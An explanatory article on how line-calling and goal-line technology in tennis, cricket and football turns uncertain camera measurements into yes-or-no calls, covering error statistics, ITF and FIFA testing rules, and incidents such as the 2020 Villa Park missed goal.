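# Line-calling technology in sport and how machine uncertainty is shown to the public

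## How a measurement becomes a yes-or-no call

Professional tennis, cricket and football now depend on line-calling technology, which uses cameras, and sometimes a sensor inside the ball, to work out where a ball or player was and settle rulings. In the fourth set of the 2007 Wimbledon final, officials called a Rafael Nadal forehand out. Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye, which was new to Wimbledon that year, measured the ball as in by 1 mm. During the match, Roger Federer unsuccessfully asked the umpire to switch the system off. According to the NZ Herald, he told reporters "I knew the ball was out".

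When a ball is called in or out by a millimetre, that millimetre has been calculated rather than seen. Cameras and software make up a tracking system, and the software computes the ball's path or position. The result is a reconstruction, not film of the event. The final "in" or "out" is the call. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), still a good introduction to how such a calculation works, the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans pointed out that the maker's own figure for its system's average error was 3.6 mm.

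### Four decisions

The tennis line call is the simplest. Under the International Tennis Federation's *Rules of Tennis* (2026), a ball that touches a line counts as touching the court inside that line, and all court measurements run to the outside of the lines. A singles court is therefore 23.77 m by 8.23 m, including the lines. A baseline may be up to 10 cm wide, but its width does not affect the call. The ball is in if any part of it touches the ground on or inside the line's outer edge.

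In cricket, the bowler aims at the wicket, three upright stumps that together measure 28 inches high and 9 inches across, with two small bails balanced on top. The batter stands in front of it with a bat and padded legs, and is out if the ball breaks the wicket. Without the leg before wicket (lbw) law, a batter could survive all day by letting the ball hit the pads. Law 36 of the *Laws of Cricket 2017 Code* (2026), which Marylebone Cricket Club (MCC) maintains for the whole game, sets several conditions for an lbw dismissal. The delivery must be legal, and it must not bounce outside the wicket on the side of the batter's legs. The ball must hit the batter's body without touching the bat first. It must hit the body in line with the wicket, or outside that line on the side away from the batter's legs if the batter made no genuine attempt to play it. It must also have been going to hit the wicket.

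For that last condition, umpires have to assume that the ball would have continued on the path it was following before the batter got in the way. A tracking system can measure where the ball bounced and where it struck the pad, but it can only project where the ball would have gone next.

The *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), the rules of football written by the International Football Association Board (IFAB), require the whole of the ball to pass over the goal line, between the posts and under the crossbar, for a goal. A tennis ball must also clear the line completely to be out, but tennis counts only the part of the ball that touches the court, while football counts its full width, even in the air.

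Offside is the hardest of the four to measure. The rule is meant to stop attackers from waiting beside the opposing goal. An attacker who is at least partly inside the opponents' half is in an offside position when the head, the trunk or a foot is closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, who is usually the last defender in front of the goalkeeper. Hands and arms do not count, and the arm begins level with the bottom of the armpit. An attacker who is level with the second-last opponent is onside. Position is judged at the first moment of contact when a team-mate plays the ball. The offside line runs through whichever part of the defender is nearest the goal, so it moves with the defender and cannot be painted on the pitch. Being in an offside position is an offence only if the player becomes involved in play, which the officials have to judge for themselves.

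### Observe, estimate, compare, announce

The systems behind these four decisions all observe the event, estimate a position, compare that position with a line, and then announce the result.

Viewers may not realise that each camera takes a series of still frames and misses most of the ball's flight. At 120 frames a second, the rate Collins and Evans assumed for the cricket system, a ball travelling at 80 miles an hour moves about a foot between frames.

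The software estimates what the cameras do not record. In each frame it picks out the pixels it takes to be the ball, then combines the views of two or more cameras to work out the ball's position in three dimensions. It then fits a path through these positions. For an lbw decision it also extends the path past the batter's leg, and the accuracy of the extension depends on how much of the flight after the bounce the cameras caught. Paul Hawkins, who developed Hawk-Eye, said in 2003 that the system needed one to two feet of travel after the bounce. In 2006 he put its accuracy at within 5 mm in most cases, but only within 20 mm when the ball struck the pad very soon after bouncing. The same system can therefore have quite different errors on two consecutive balls.

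The software compares the ball's estimated position with a line that is itself a model. The sociologists Collins and Evans doubted that anyone could define the edge of a painted line on grass, or of a furry ball, to the nearest millimetre. Someone also has to choose a rule for turning an uncertain position into a yes-or-no answer. Hawk-Eye's patent application describes a "hit" in cricket as a case where the probability of the ball hitting the stumps exceeds a given threshold. Collins and Evans asked for the threshold, and the probability on each occasion, to be public.

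The announcement is a single word or signal, usually with an animation for the crowd. A human line judge follows much the same steps, but watches the ball by eye and shouts the call. Cricket also has a mechanical test. It can be very hard to see whether a ball has brushed a stump, so the decision depends on whether a bail fell. If none did, the batter is not out, even if the ball clearly touched the stump. In an lbw decision the ball never reaches the stumps, so a person or machine has to estimate whether it would have hit them.

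### Error, and the words for it

Suppose a traveller hangs a test weight of exactly 20 kg on a luggage scale five times and reads 20.3, 20.1, 20.4, 19.9 and 20.3 kg. The average is 20.2 kg, so the scale seems to read 0.2 kg too heavy. This is systematic error, which shifts every measurement of the same kind in the same direction. The traveller can remove it by subtracting 0.2 kg from each reading, but noticed it only because the true weight was already known.

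After the subtraction, errors of +0.1, −0.1, +0.2, −0.3 and +0.1 kg remain. This is random error, which varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. The traveller cannot subtract it because nobody knows whether the error in a given reading was positive or negative.

The mean error is the average size of these errors, ignoring their direction, which is 0.16 kg here. People easily mistake it for a limit, but one of the five readings missed by 0.3 kg, nearly twice the mean. The standard deviation describes the same scatter but gives more weight to large errors. To calculate it, you square each error, add the squares, divide by one less than the number of readings, and take the square root, which gives 0.2 kg for the scale. Random errors often follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve. When they do, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean error, about 95% of errors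 are smaller than two standard deviations, and about 99% are smaller than 2.6.

Five readings are too few to rely on, but if several hundred more gave the same figures, the traveller could draw a range of 0.4 kg either side of any corrected reading, and about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true weight. This range is called a 95% confidence interval.

Tolerance differs from all of these because somebody chooses it. An inspector who passes any scale that reads within 0.5 kg of the truth has set a tolerance of 0.5 kg. A scale that passes can still be 0.4 kg off on a particular suitcase.

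### Where the doubt goes

Now let the airline set a limit of 23 kg, so that the check-in desk needs a yes or a no. If the corrected reading is 22.0 kg, the bag is five standard deviations under the limit and the traveller can stop worrying. The chance that the bag is really too heavy rises quickly after that, assuming normal errors and no prior reason to expect one weight near the limit over another:

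| Corrected reading | Answer at the desk | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 22.0 kg | Under the limit | Less than one in a million |
| 22.6 kg | Under the limit | About 2% |
| 22.8 kg | Under the limit | About 16% |
| 22.9 kg | Under the limit | About 31% |

The answer is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how far the weight is from the limit relative to the scatter of the scale's readings. The yes-or-no answer discards that distance. This doesn't matter for the bag at 22.0 kg, where there was no doubt worth reporting, but for the bag at 22.9 kg it hides nearly one chance in three of being wrong. Collins and Evans write that "A decision is not a measurement" and add that errors matter most when the decision is hardest.

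The borderline zone is the band around a line in which a system's error could change the call, and in tennis it is narrow. George Mather, who analysed 1,380 challenges by players, told the sociologists Collins and Evans that the ball had bounced within 5 mm of the line in roughly 13% of them and within 10 mm in roughly 25%. About three quarters of the calls that players chose to dispute were therefore not especially close. These shares are approximate because Mather relied on Hawk-Eye's own measurements. Collins and Evans accept that the machine is much more accurate than a human judge away from the line. They object to how it reports close calls, because a ball that is in by 1 mm gets the same call as a ball that is in by 10 cm.

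A sport cannot leave a point undecided. Under the ITF rules, the original call stands if the review system cannot reach a decision for any reason. The review procedures have no similar provision for when the system reaches a decision by a millimetre. In cricket, a provision known as umpire's call leaves the on-field decision in place when the tracking result is marginal.

### From television graphic to official

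The British broadcaster Channel 4 first used Hawk-Eye on 21 May 2001, when England played Pakistan at Lord's, to show viewers whether the ball in an lbw appeal would have hit the stumps. Umpires still made their decisions without it, and international cricket did not use it for reviews until the end of that decade.

Tennis let the system decide calls sooner. From March 2006, players at some professional tournaments could challenge a line call and have the system's reconstruction settle it. Later that year the US Open became the first of the four Grand Slam tournaments to allow this, and Wimbledon followed in 2007 on two courts.

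Football's rule-makers, IFAB, resisted for longer. In March 2010 they voted against goal-line technology, which tells the referee within a second whether the whole ball has crossed the line. At the World Cup a few months later, the officials missed that a shot by England's Frank Lampard had clearly crossed the line, and in July 2012 IFAB approved the technology. The 2022 World Cup used semi-automated offside technology, which tracks the players and the ball and proposes an offside decision for officials to confirm. At that tournament, the proposals went to the video assistant referee (VAR), an official who checks decisions on video.

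Tennis has been replacing its line judges with electronic line calling, in which a tracking system makes every call live, so there is no human call to challenge. The Australian Open adopted it for all matches in 2021, and Wimbledon did the same in 2025.

At the 2026 World Cup, FIFA, football's world governing body, changed its offside system to send clear offsides directly to the officials on the pitch, so that an assistant referee could raise the flag at once. "Clear" meant more than 10 cm, according to *FIFA's New AI Offside Tech Promises Faster Calls at World Cup 2026* in Open Magazine. The officiating team still handled the closest cases, according to *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* from TNT Sports.

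## How tennis systems locate the bounce, and how far off they can be

A tennis tracking system has to work out where a ball about 6.7 cm wide first touched the ground, in a contact that lasts less than a hundredth of a second. Collins and Evans found only one engineering account of how Hawk-Eye does this, a dense 2003 paper by Owens, Harris and Stennett with little on accuracy. The three wrote it at Roke Manor Research, the consultancy that developed the tennis system for Hawk-Eye Innovations. Hawk-Eye's short brochure *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) describes much the same steps, although the cameras have improved a great deal since 2003.

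### From the court survey to the bounce

Technicians first survey the court. Paul Hawkins told The New York Sun (*Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth*) that courts are not flat and that the highest part can be 2 cm above the rest. Height matters because tennis balls land at a shallow angle. The ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), the current rules for testing these systems, call for pre-tournament test shots at 15 to 20 degrees to the ground. At 15 degrees, a ball travels 3.7 mm forward for every millimetre it falls. If the software's map of the court is 1 mm too low at some spot, every bounce there at that angle will be placed 3.7 mm too deep. A 2 cm rise missing from the map would move the bounce by more than 7 cm. This error is systematic, so averaging over more shots does not remove it.

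The technicians also calibrate each camera. They work out where it is, which way it points and how its lens bends the image, so that every pixel corresponds to a known line of sight across the court. The 2003 system used the broadcasters' cameras, which turn and zoom during play, so the software had to keep working out each camera's direction from the court lines. Sometimes a player hid the lines or they fell outside the picture. Hawk-Eye now uses its own fixed cameras. Published counts differ: ten in Cosmos' *Order in the court*, about 12 for Wimbledon in Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point* (2025), and 18 for the same tournament in Sky Sports' *Wimbledon*. Even a fixed camera moves in the wind, and Hawk-Eye includes camera wobble in its tests. If a camera 50 m from the ball turned by a hundredth of a degree, its line of sight would miss the ball by almost 9 mm.

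The software has to find the ball in each picture and estimate its centre. In 2003 a ball in a long shot could take up as few as two pixels. If those two pixels spanned its width, each covered more than 3 cm. A fast ball could also smear into a streak, so the software had to choose which point on the streak to use. Most of the error in estimating the centre is random, but a shadow across one side of the ball can shift the estimate in the same direction in frame after frame.

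A picture may contain several things that look like a tennis ball. Owens, Harris and Stennett joined these candidates across successive pictures into short track segments, which they called tracklets. A real ball, unlike most stray patches of white, produces a smooth run of segments. Their software combined the segments from three cameras into a three-dimensional path quite late in the process.

A serve at 50 metres a second travels 1.7 m between pictures at around 30 frames a second, the rate Collins and Evans gave for standard broadcast cameras. At the 340 frames a second that Ingenia reported for Wimbledon in 2025, the same serve travels 15 cm. Even then, a camera takes at most three or four pictures while the ball is on the ground, and would record the first instant of contact only by chance.

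The software triangulates the ball's position on the court from several cameras' pictures. Each picture places the ball somewhere along one camera's line of sight, and lines of sight from different places should cross at the ball. In practice, small errors stop the lines from quite meeting, so the software chooses the point that fits all of them best. Two cameras side by side locate the ball less accurately, because their lines cross at a narrow angle and a tiny error moves the crossing point a long way towards or away from them. At Wimbledon, at least five cameras cover every bounce, according to Sports Destination Management's *Innovative Line-Calling System Takes Center Stage at Wimbledon*.

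The software then fits a path through all these positions. This reduces random error, because an error to the left in one frame tends to cancel an error to the right in another, but it cannot correct errors caused by a badly calibrated camera. The fit works best with pictures from both before and after the bounce. A half-volley, hit almost as soon as the ball comes up, leaves hardly any pictures from after the bounce, so the 2003 software inserted a "dummy" track calculated from the incoming speed, an assumed loss of speed in the bounce, and gravity.

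The software tracks the ball's centre, but a line call depends on which part of the court the ball's surface touched. A ball flattens as it lands, and within limits it flattens more the faster it comes down, so a hard-hit ball can touch a line that a gentler one with the same centre would miss. It then slides or rolls before it lifts off, and how far depends on its angle, speed and spin and on the surface. The ITF asks every applicant how its software deals with sliding and with a contact area that is not circular. Fuzz also complicates the call. Photonics Media reported that Auto-Ref, an early rival to Hawk-Eye, was accurate to 4 to 5 mm, which is comparable to the depth of the fuzz on a ball.

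Finally, the system has to locate the line. The 2003 software photographed each line in short sections, found the centre of each section and joined the centres into a straight line with no width. Collins and Evans guessed that it then added half the line's nominal width to find the edge. If so, the true edge of a line painted 2 mm too wide would be 1 mm from the modelled edge, which is as large as some of the margins that decide points.

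Collins and Evans also suspected that the error is largest along the ball's direction of travel, and the geometry of a shallow landing supports this. Most shots cross the baseline and service line nearly head-on, so this error should matter most there. Most sideline calls depend on the much smaller sideways error.

### What the published figures mean

A Hawk-Eye speaker quoted in the Australian Academy of Science's *Tracking tennis balls with Hawk-Eye* linked the company's 3.6 mm mean error to the ITF's approval test, which requires an average error below 5 mm. Hawk-Eye's brochure gives a mean error of 2.6 mm and also attributes it to ITF testing. It is unclear why the two figures differ.

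Roke, the firm that developed the system, describes the ball's path as "accurate to within 3.6 millimetres", which presents the average error as if it were the maximum. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 42% of them are larger than 3.6 mm.

A newer figure of 2.2 mm is harder to interpret. Zeitler (2025), in *New electronic line calling at Wimbledon*, wrote that the company promises a "2.2 mm margin of error", and Sports Destination Management used the same phrase, but neither defined it. A pollster's margin of error is usually half the width of a 95% confidence interval. That meaning seems unlikely here, because it would put Hawk-Eye's mean error at about 0.9 mm, a quarter of the older figure and no larger than the uncertainty in the ITF's own reference measurements in 2004. If 2.2 mm were a maximum, the mean would be smaller still. The figure is most likely another mean, an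 inference based on the company's earlier figures of this size, which were means.

### How the ITF tests a system

The ITF first tested Hawk-Eye in Hampshire in December 2004. According to the ITF's *Line Calling* (2021), machines fired balls at the lines at 30 to 50 metres a second while testers filmed at four locations with a high-speed camera about 1 cm above the court, taking 2,000 pictures a second. From these images, they could read the true landing point to within 0.9 mm. Some uncertainty remains because somebody has to decide which frame shows the first contact. Hawkins gave this as a reason why "no system could achieve 0 mm", in a reply quoted in *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (Lippe and Kerschbaumer, 2008).

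By 2008 a system had to call every ball correctly unless it landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge, keep its average error on any one line to 5 mm or less, and never be off by more than 10 mm. The ITF gave Collins and Evans two examples. If a ball landed 4 mm out and the system measured it as 2 mm in, the result was acceptable, although the call was wrong. If the system measured the same ball as 8 mm in, it failed, because the error was 12 mm.

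A full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, of which about ten landed within 5 mm of the line. That is far too few to measure how often a system gets the closest calls wrong. A system that got a quarter of them wrong would still call all ten correctly about one time in 18, and the ITF did not require all ten to be correct.

The same three limits were in the ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2020), and they still apply at the top of the game. In the ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025), the federation announced Gold, Silver and Bronze levels, with Gold for the Grand Slams and the main professional tours. The current accuracy requirements, and the permitted rate of missed or incorrect calls for a live system, are as follows:

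| Level | Correct calls within 25 mm of the line | Correct calls from 25 to 100 mm | Missed or incorrect live calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | All, with a 5 mm tolerance | All | At most 1 per 12 hours |
| Silver | 80% | 95% | At most 1 per 6 hours |
| Bronze | 75% on lines along the court, 65% on lines across it | 85% | At most 1 per 4 hours |

The lower Bronze requirement for lines across the court fits the idea that error is larger along the ball's flight. The last column needs some care because, although the ITF audits match data for missed and incorrect calls, its auditors record an incorrect call only when it "was clearly wrong", so a 2 mm error would not count.

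An accuracy test now requires at least ten bounces at each of at least five places on the court, and a Gold system must undergo several such tests. For Silver and Bronze, at least three bounces at each place must land within 25 mm of the line's outer edge. The ITF sets no such minimum for Gold, where close calls matter most.

There is also a shorter check at tournaments. An official chooses the locations, the vendor fires ten shots at each of three, and the official works out a score:

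score = 10 × (A + T + W) ÷ √n

Here A is the average error in millimetres, T is the number of errors above 10 mm, W is the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance, and n is the number of shots. A Gold system passes if the score is below 10. With 30 shots, an average error of 3.6 mm, and T and W both zero, the score is 6.6. One error above 10 mm raises the score to 8.4, which still passes, even though a single error of that size breaks the limit for Gold classification. A second raises it to 10.2, and the official then moves on to a fourth location.

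### The chance that a close call is wrong

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much to trust any particular call. Let *d* be the distance the system measures between the ball and the outer edge of the line, and let σ be the standard deviation of its error in that direction. A ball that the system puts *d* inside the edge was really out if the system placed it more than *d* too far in. If the errors are normal and average out to zero, and the ball was as likely beforehand to land just in as just out, then:

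chance of a wrong call = Φ(−*d*/σ)

If the errors are normally distributed, a mean error of 3.6 mm implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm. A ball called in or out by 1 mm is then only 0.22 standard deviations from the line, and the call is wrong about 41% of the time.

| Measured distance from the edge | Mean error 3.6 mm | Mean error 2.6 mm | Mean error 2.2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% | 38% | 36% |
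| 2 mm | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| 3 mm | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| 5 mm | 13% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 10 mm | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Better equipment greatly improves calls on balls that land 5 mm from the line but helps very little at 1 mm. Even if the 2.2 mm figure is the half-width of a 95% interval, about 19% of calls at 1 mm would still be wrong.

Hawk-Eye's errors may not follow a normal distribution. If they did, with a mean error of 3.6 mm, about 2.6% of them would exceed 10 mm, and the system would get through 100 test shots without such an error only about 7% of the time. Hawk-Eye passed, so either its mean error in the test was smaller or its largest errors are rarer than a normal distribution implies. Collins and Evans allowed that there might be a physical upper limit on the errors. The shape of the distribution hardly matters for very close calls. If every error up to 7.2 mm were equally likely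 and larger ones never happened, the mean would still be 3.6 mm, and a call made by a 1 mm margin would be wrong 43% of the time.

Bias would matter more. If a small error in the court map made the system place balls 1 mm too far in at one baseline, a ball measured there as 1 mm in would be equally likely to be in or out.

Based on the 3.6 mm mean error Hawk-Eye was publishing at the time, there is a 41% chance that Nadal's forehand in the 2007 Wimbledon final was out. Hawkins told The New York Sun that the ball was almost certainly in, but that he could not guarantee it because the system had a range of plus or minus 3 mm. If that range covered 95% of errors, the chance of a wrong call was still about 26%. In its written analysis, the company accepted that it could not prove the ball was in.

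Hawk-Eye's better argument was that people and television replays can miss the ball's first contact with the ground. Television cameras took about a third as many pictures a second as Hawk-Eye's, and replays tend to show the ball as it leaves the ground. A ball can touch the back of the line, slide, and lift off beyond it, so it looks long to everybody. This explains how Federer, the umpire and the television audience could all have been wrong. But the ball would have looked much the same if it had first touched the ground 4 mm past the line, so what they saw is weak evidence either way, and Hawk-Eye's measurement only slightly favours "in".

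Tournaments have sometimes presented close calls with little caution. Wimbledon's website (2015) reported that the system had "proved" a shot by Ivo Karlovic against Andy Murray went wide by barely a millimetre. Even with a 2.2 mm mean error, a call that close is wrong more than a third of the time.

Even with these errors, the systems appear to be more accurate than human line judges. Verdict cites research suggesting that officials may misjudge about 8.2% of balls that land within 100 mm of a line. If bounces are spread evenly over that band, a machine's share of wrong calls is half its mean error divided by the width of the band, which is 1.8% for a mean error of 3.6 mm and 1.1% for 2.2 mm. By the same formula, a line judge who gets 8.2% wrong has a mean error of about 16 mm, though this is a rough figure because human errors probably do not fall evenly on both sides of the line.

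By August 2007, men on the professional tour had challenged 2,262 calls, and Hawk-Eye had overturned 859 of them, or 38%. This is much higher than the judges' overall error rate because players choose which calls to challenge. Applying the formula to Mather's figures for how close to the line challenged balls landed suggests that the machine's own ruling was wrong in about 3% to 5% of challenges. That is a good record, but the LTA, which governs tennis in Britain, goes further in its guidance for officials, stating that live calling leaves "no incorrect calls during the match" apart from operators' mistakes.

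### Marks on the court

Players who distrust a call often point to the mark the ball left. In a 2007 match against Nadal in Dubai, Mikhail Youzhny challenged a call, and Hawk-Eye ruled that his shot had touched the line. Nadal complained that the mark, still visible on the court, was outside the line, and even Youzhny agreed that the ball appeared to have gone out.

The ITF warns that ball marks can be misleading, for reasons that depend on the surface. On a hard court, the ball may not press hard enough to leave a mark until some time after it first touches the ground. The mark is then smaller than the contact area, so a ball that clipped the line can leave a mark wholly beyond it, as may have happened in Dubai. On clay, the ball pushes particles into others that it never touched, so the mark can be larger than the contact area, and a ball that just missed the line can leave a mark that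 reaches it. Because this effect enlarges the mark, a clear gap between the mark and the line is evidence that the ball was out, even if the system called it in.

One of the best-known disputes of 2025 happened on clay in Madrid, where a shot down the line by Alejandro Davidovich Fokina against Alexander Zverev left the system looking wrong, as Zeitler recalled that summer. Later, on the grass at Wimbledon, operators switched off part of the tracking by mistake during one match, but most of the complaints were about ordinary close calls. After losing to Marin Cilic, Jack Draper said that some balls had left marks that did not fit the calls, and that "There's no way the chalk would have showed that". The ITF considers chalk dust an unreliable clue, and Draper accepted that the differences were a matter of millimetres. Emma Raducanu was sure that a shot by Aryna Sabalenka had been out, and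 Carlos Alcaraz told an umpire that he doubted some of the calls, according to Ubitennis' *Wimbledon Embraces Electronic Line Calling But Players Have Their Doubts*. Taylor Fritz and Novak Djokovic preferred the machine, Fritz because nobody has to argue about calls any more and Djokovic because it probably makes fewer mistakes than a line judge.

As Belinda Bencic told reporters, line calling "depends how it's installed". An error in the court map or in a camera's calibration can shift every call on one line in the same direction, perhaps for a whole day. Players on that court could notice the error, but the on-site check might miss it because the official tests only three or four places.

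The ITF judges accuracy from high-speed film alone and uses ball marks only to help choose which bounces to analyse. That is sensible in a test, but a player in a match has no such film, and on clay the mark may be the best independent evidence available. The French Open kept its line judges in 2025, partly because officials there can inspect the marks. The ITF also requires more testing for clay than for grass. A live system with Gold status on hard courts needs only one further accuracy test for grass. For clay it must also pass match-play testing, an audit of four or five matches from each of two red-clay tournaments, and trials at real tournaments, first for reviewing calls and then for making them live with line judges as a back-up.

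## Goal-line technology and the calls that never came

Goal-line technology in football is in one way easier than line calling in tennis, because each goal has a single line to watch and the ball is more than three times as wide. But players are more likely to hide the ball, since a tennis ball usually bounces in the open, while a football about to cross the goal line may be underneath a goalkeeper.

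### Cameras, cables and one signal

Most of these systems use cameras. The camera systems that FIFA licenses have seven cameras for each goal, mounted as high in the stadium as possible. As in tennis, the software finds the ball in each picture and triangulates its position, which requires views from at least two cameras. For a goal, the whole ball has to cross the line, so its centre must be about 11 cm past the far edge.

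Other systems use magnetic fields. DW's *Goal-line tracker* (2011) described one from the German company Cairos, in which thin cables under the turf and behind the goal produced a weak field. A sensor and transmitter in the ball measured the field and sent the readings to antennas behind the goal. Human bodies barely disturb such a field, so the system can detect the ball even when a goalkeeper is covering it. Thomas von der Grün of the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits told DW, "If the ball is covered for whatever reason, the camera can't see it." He thought systems with electronics in the ball were the most reliable, although metal could interfere with them. His institute had a stake in the matter because it developed a magnetic system called GoalRef. IFAB approved both GoalRef and Hawk-Eye in July 2012, but leagues mostly bought camera systems. Of the 144 stadiums on FIFA's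 list in September 2024, 135 used Hawk-Eye.

With both kinds of system, if the software finds that the ball has crossed the line, the match officials' watches vibrate and show a goal within one second. FIFA's *Goal-line technology (GLT) specifications*, the rules for the 2011 tests, specified only this message. The watch has no signal for "no goal" or "unsure".

A fast ball can cross the line and come out again before anybody sees it. FIFA's *Goal-Line Technology*, a guide for competition organisers, estimates that the human eye can handle only about 16 images a second, so a ball has to stay behind the line for about 60 milliseconds to be seen there. That is a crude model of eyesight, but a shot at 120 km/h travels 2 m in that time, which is long enough for it to hit the underside of the crossbar, cross the line and bounce out.

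### What a certificate covers

In February 2011 FIFA had ten goal-line systems tested, and none met all its requirements, which, according to DW, included 100% accuracy. FIFA then invited companies to try again with lower pass marks, a change that SVG Europe's *FIFA lowers bar on goal-line tech* called a "crucial concession".

The new first phase had three accuracy tests. In the first, a machine at least 6 m from the line shot balls at an open goal, including some near misses and shots into the side-netting, and the system had to get every one right. In the second, a sled carried the ball slowly across the line, and the system had to get 90% of the goal situations right within 3 cm either way. In the third, the machine fired balls at a wall about the size of a goalkeeper while dummy players blocked the view. The pass mark was again 90%, but the tolerance was 3 cm one way and 5 cm the other.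 A system could therefore pass the second and third tests even if its error exceeded the tolerance one time in ten.

Herbert Fandel, head of refereeing at the German football federation, thought a 3 cm margin of error was too large. He pointed out that a Ukrainian shot against England at Euro 2012, which the officials had missed, was only a few centimetres behind the line. FourFourTwo's *German FA lukewarm over goal-line technology* reports FIFA's reply that the 3 cm rule had applied only to initial testing and that the approved systems had met much stricter criteria. However, Inside World Football's *IFAB tighten goalline tech laws to improve accuracy* gives 3 cm as the maximum in FIFA's 2012 testing manual, which governed the first licences. The systems may have done better than the manual required. Germany's top league, the Bundesliga, also called the margin "simply too big for us", according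 to Fox Sports' *Rule-makers raise goal-line tech requirements*. In October 2013 IFAB halved it to 1.5 cm for the 2014 manual, still three times the tolerance the ITF allows a Gold tennis system.

A licensed system also has to pass what FIFA's *Goal-Line Technology Implementation* calls the final installation test in every stadium where a league installs it. The resulting certificate lasts 12 months. Labosport's *About Goal Line Technology* describes testing with ball cannons and video at 2,000 pictures a second, and staging marginal goals and goals with a restricted view. The referee also checks the system before each match and, if it fails, has to reject it at least 45 minutes before kick-off.

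The public learns little from all this except that a stadium passed. Companies that entered the 2011 tests had to give up any right to receive their own results. For the 2014 World Cup, the German camera system GoalControl had to get about 2,400 test incidents right across 12 stadiums, according to Power Systems Design's *Goal-line technology in the spotlight at FIFA*. *The Millimetre Margin*, an article by Michaelides on Hawk-Eye's own website, claims accuracy of under 1 mm in FIFA's installation tests, but doesn't say whether this is an average or a maximum, or whether it applies to slow or fast balls. The figure can only describe balls that enough cameras could see.

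### Villa Park, June 2020

On 17 June 2020 Aston Villa played Sheffield United in an empty stadium, in the Premier League's first match after a three-month break for Covid-19. In the 42nd minute Oliver Norwood of Sheffield United took a free kick. Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, fumbled the ball and carried it over his own goal line. The referee, Michael Oliver, got no alert on his watch or in his earpiece, and play went on. The match ended 0–0.

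Hawk-Eye apologised the same evening. In a statement quoted in the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review*, it said that Nyland, a Villa defender and the goalpost had blocked the view of all seven cameras, and that it had never seen so much obstruction in over 9,000 matches. It added that the system had passed its pre-match check and had "remained functional throughout". This was probably true, but a pre-match check can only detect faults present before kick-off. It cannot predict that two players and a post will block the cameras 42 minutes into the game.

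A video assistant referee (VAR) was watching the match from Stockley Park, west of London, and could have corrected the mistake. FourFourTwo's *Why were Blades’ celebrations cut short by technology?* points out that nothing in IFAB's VAR protocol prevents a check on whether the ball crossed the line. PGMOL, which runs professional refereeing in England, agreed that the VAR was able to check. RTÉ's *Hawk-Eye apologise for missing Sheffield United goal* reports its explanation that the VAR did not intervene because the officials on the pitch had received no signal. The missing signal therefore misled the referee and also kept the VAR, the one person in a position to notice the failure, from intervening.

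Sheffield United's manager, Chris Wilder, said that everyone had known it was a goal and that the VAR should have given it. Villa's manager, Dean Smith, admitted that his side "got away with one". Sky Sports reported afterwards that the league had no plans to change its VAR rules. Villa avoided relegation that season by one point. If Sheffield United had won 1–0 and every other result had stayed the same, Villa would have gone down on goal difference and Bournemouth would have stayed up.

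The VAR's decision was understandable. FIFA tells competition organisers that a goal-line system must be able to judge a heavily obscured ball, and that video replays cannot guarantee this. Its guide also warns that some camera angles make it easy to misjudge where the ball is. An official following this advice would trust the watch over the screen. That is the right choice when the ball is a centimetre either side of the line and the system's cameras have a good view of it, but at Villa Park they had almost no view.

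How much a silent watch should count depends on how likely the system was to miss that particular goal. Let *g* be the chance that the ball crossed the line, judged from everything except the watch, and let *m* be the chance that the system misses a goal of that kind. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, then:

chance of a goal, given silence = *gm* ÷ (*gm* + 1 − *g*)

If the officials think a goal is as likely as not and the watch stays silent, the chance of a goal depends on how often the system misses one. With a clear view, it might miss one goal in a thousand, and the chance falls to 0.1%. If the ball is under a pile of players and the system would miss half of such goals, the chance falls only to 33%. If the system is certain to miss, the chance stays at 50%, because the watch would have been silent either way. At Villa Park, the film should have made the officials much more than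 50% sure of a goal. If they were 95% sure and the system would miss half of such goals, the chance after a silent watch would still be 90%.

### "No goal" and "no reading"

The same thing happened to Huddersfield Town in September 2022, against Blackpool in the Championship, England's second tier. Yuta Nakayama got the ball over the line, but the referee's watch gave no signal, and neither the referee nor the assistants saw the goal. The league had no VAR, and Huddersfield lost 1–0. Sky Sports' *Huddersfield and English Football League receive apology from Hawk-Eye for goal-line technology* reports the company's explanation that players, goalkeeper and post had hidden the ball and "a decision could not be determined by the system". Hawk-Eye also said that the system sends a signal when two or more of the seven cameras can see the ball.

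These two remarks suggest that the software can distinguish a ball that did not cross the goal line from one it has lost track of, since it must count the cameras that have a view of the ball, but the officials receive no signal in either case.

Players often hide the ball in goalmouths, and a referee whose watch buzzed with a "no reading" message at every corner kick would soon ignore it. But the software could send the message only when it loses the ball close to the line, and could send it to the VAR instead of the referee. At Villa Park that would have been enough to get the decision right. At Huddersfield the officials had not seen the goal, so they might still have got it wrong, but they would have known that the decision was theirs.

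In France, a video assistant had already corrected a goal-line technology error on 10 January 2018, awarding a goal that GoalControl failed to signal in the League Cup quarter-final between Amiens and Paris Saint-Germain. On the same night, in Angers against Montpellier, the system made the referee's watch vibrate when there was no goal. World Soccer Talk's *France halts goal-line technology after mishaps* (2018) quotes the league's director general, Didier Quillot, calling the two errors "unacceptable". The league had already sent the company a formal notice in December after "numerous failings", as Willis (2018) noted in *Goal-line technology suspended*, and it suspended the system the day after the matches. Twelve days later it ended the contract, which had been due to run until June 2019, according to World Soccer Talk's *French league ends goal-line technology contract* (2018). GoalControl's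 system had passed the World Cup tests in all 12 stadiums less than four years earlier.

### How much 9,000 matches can prove

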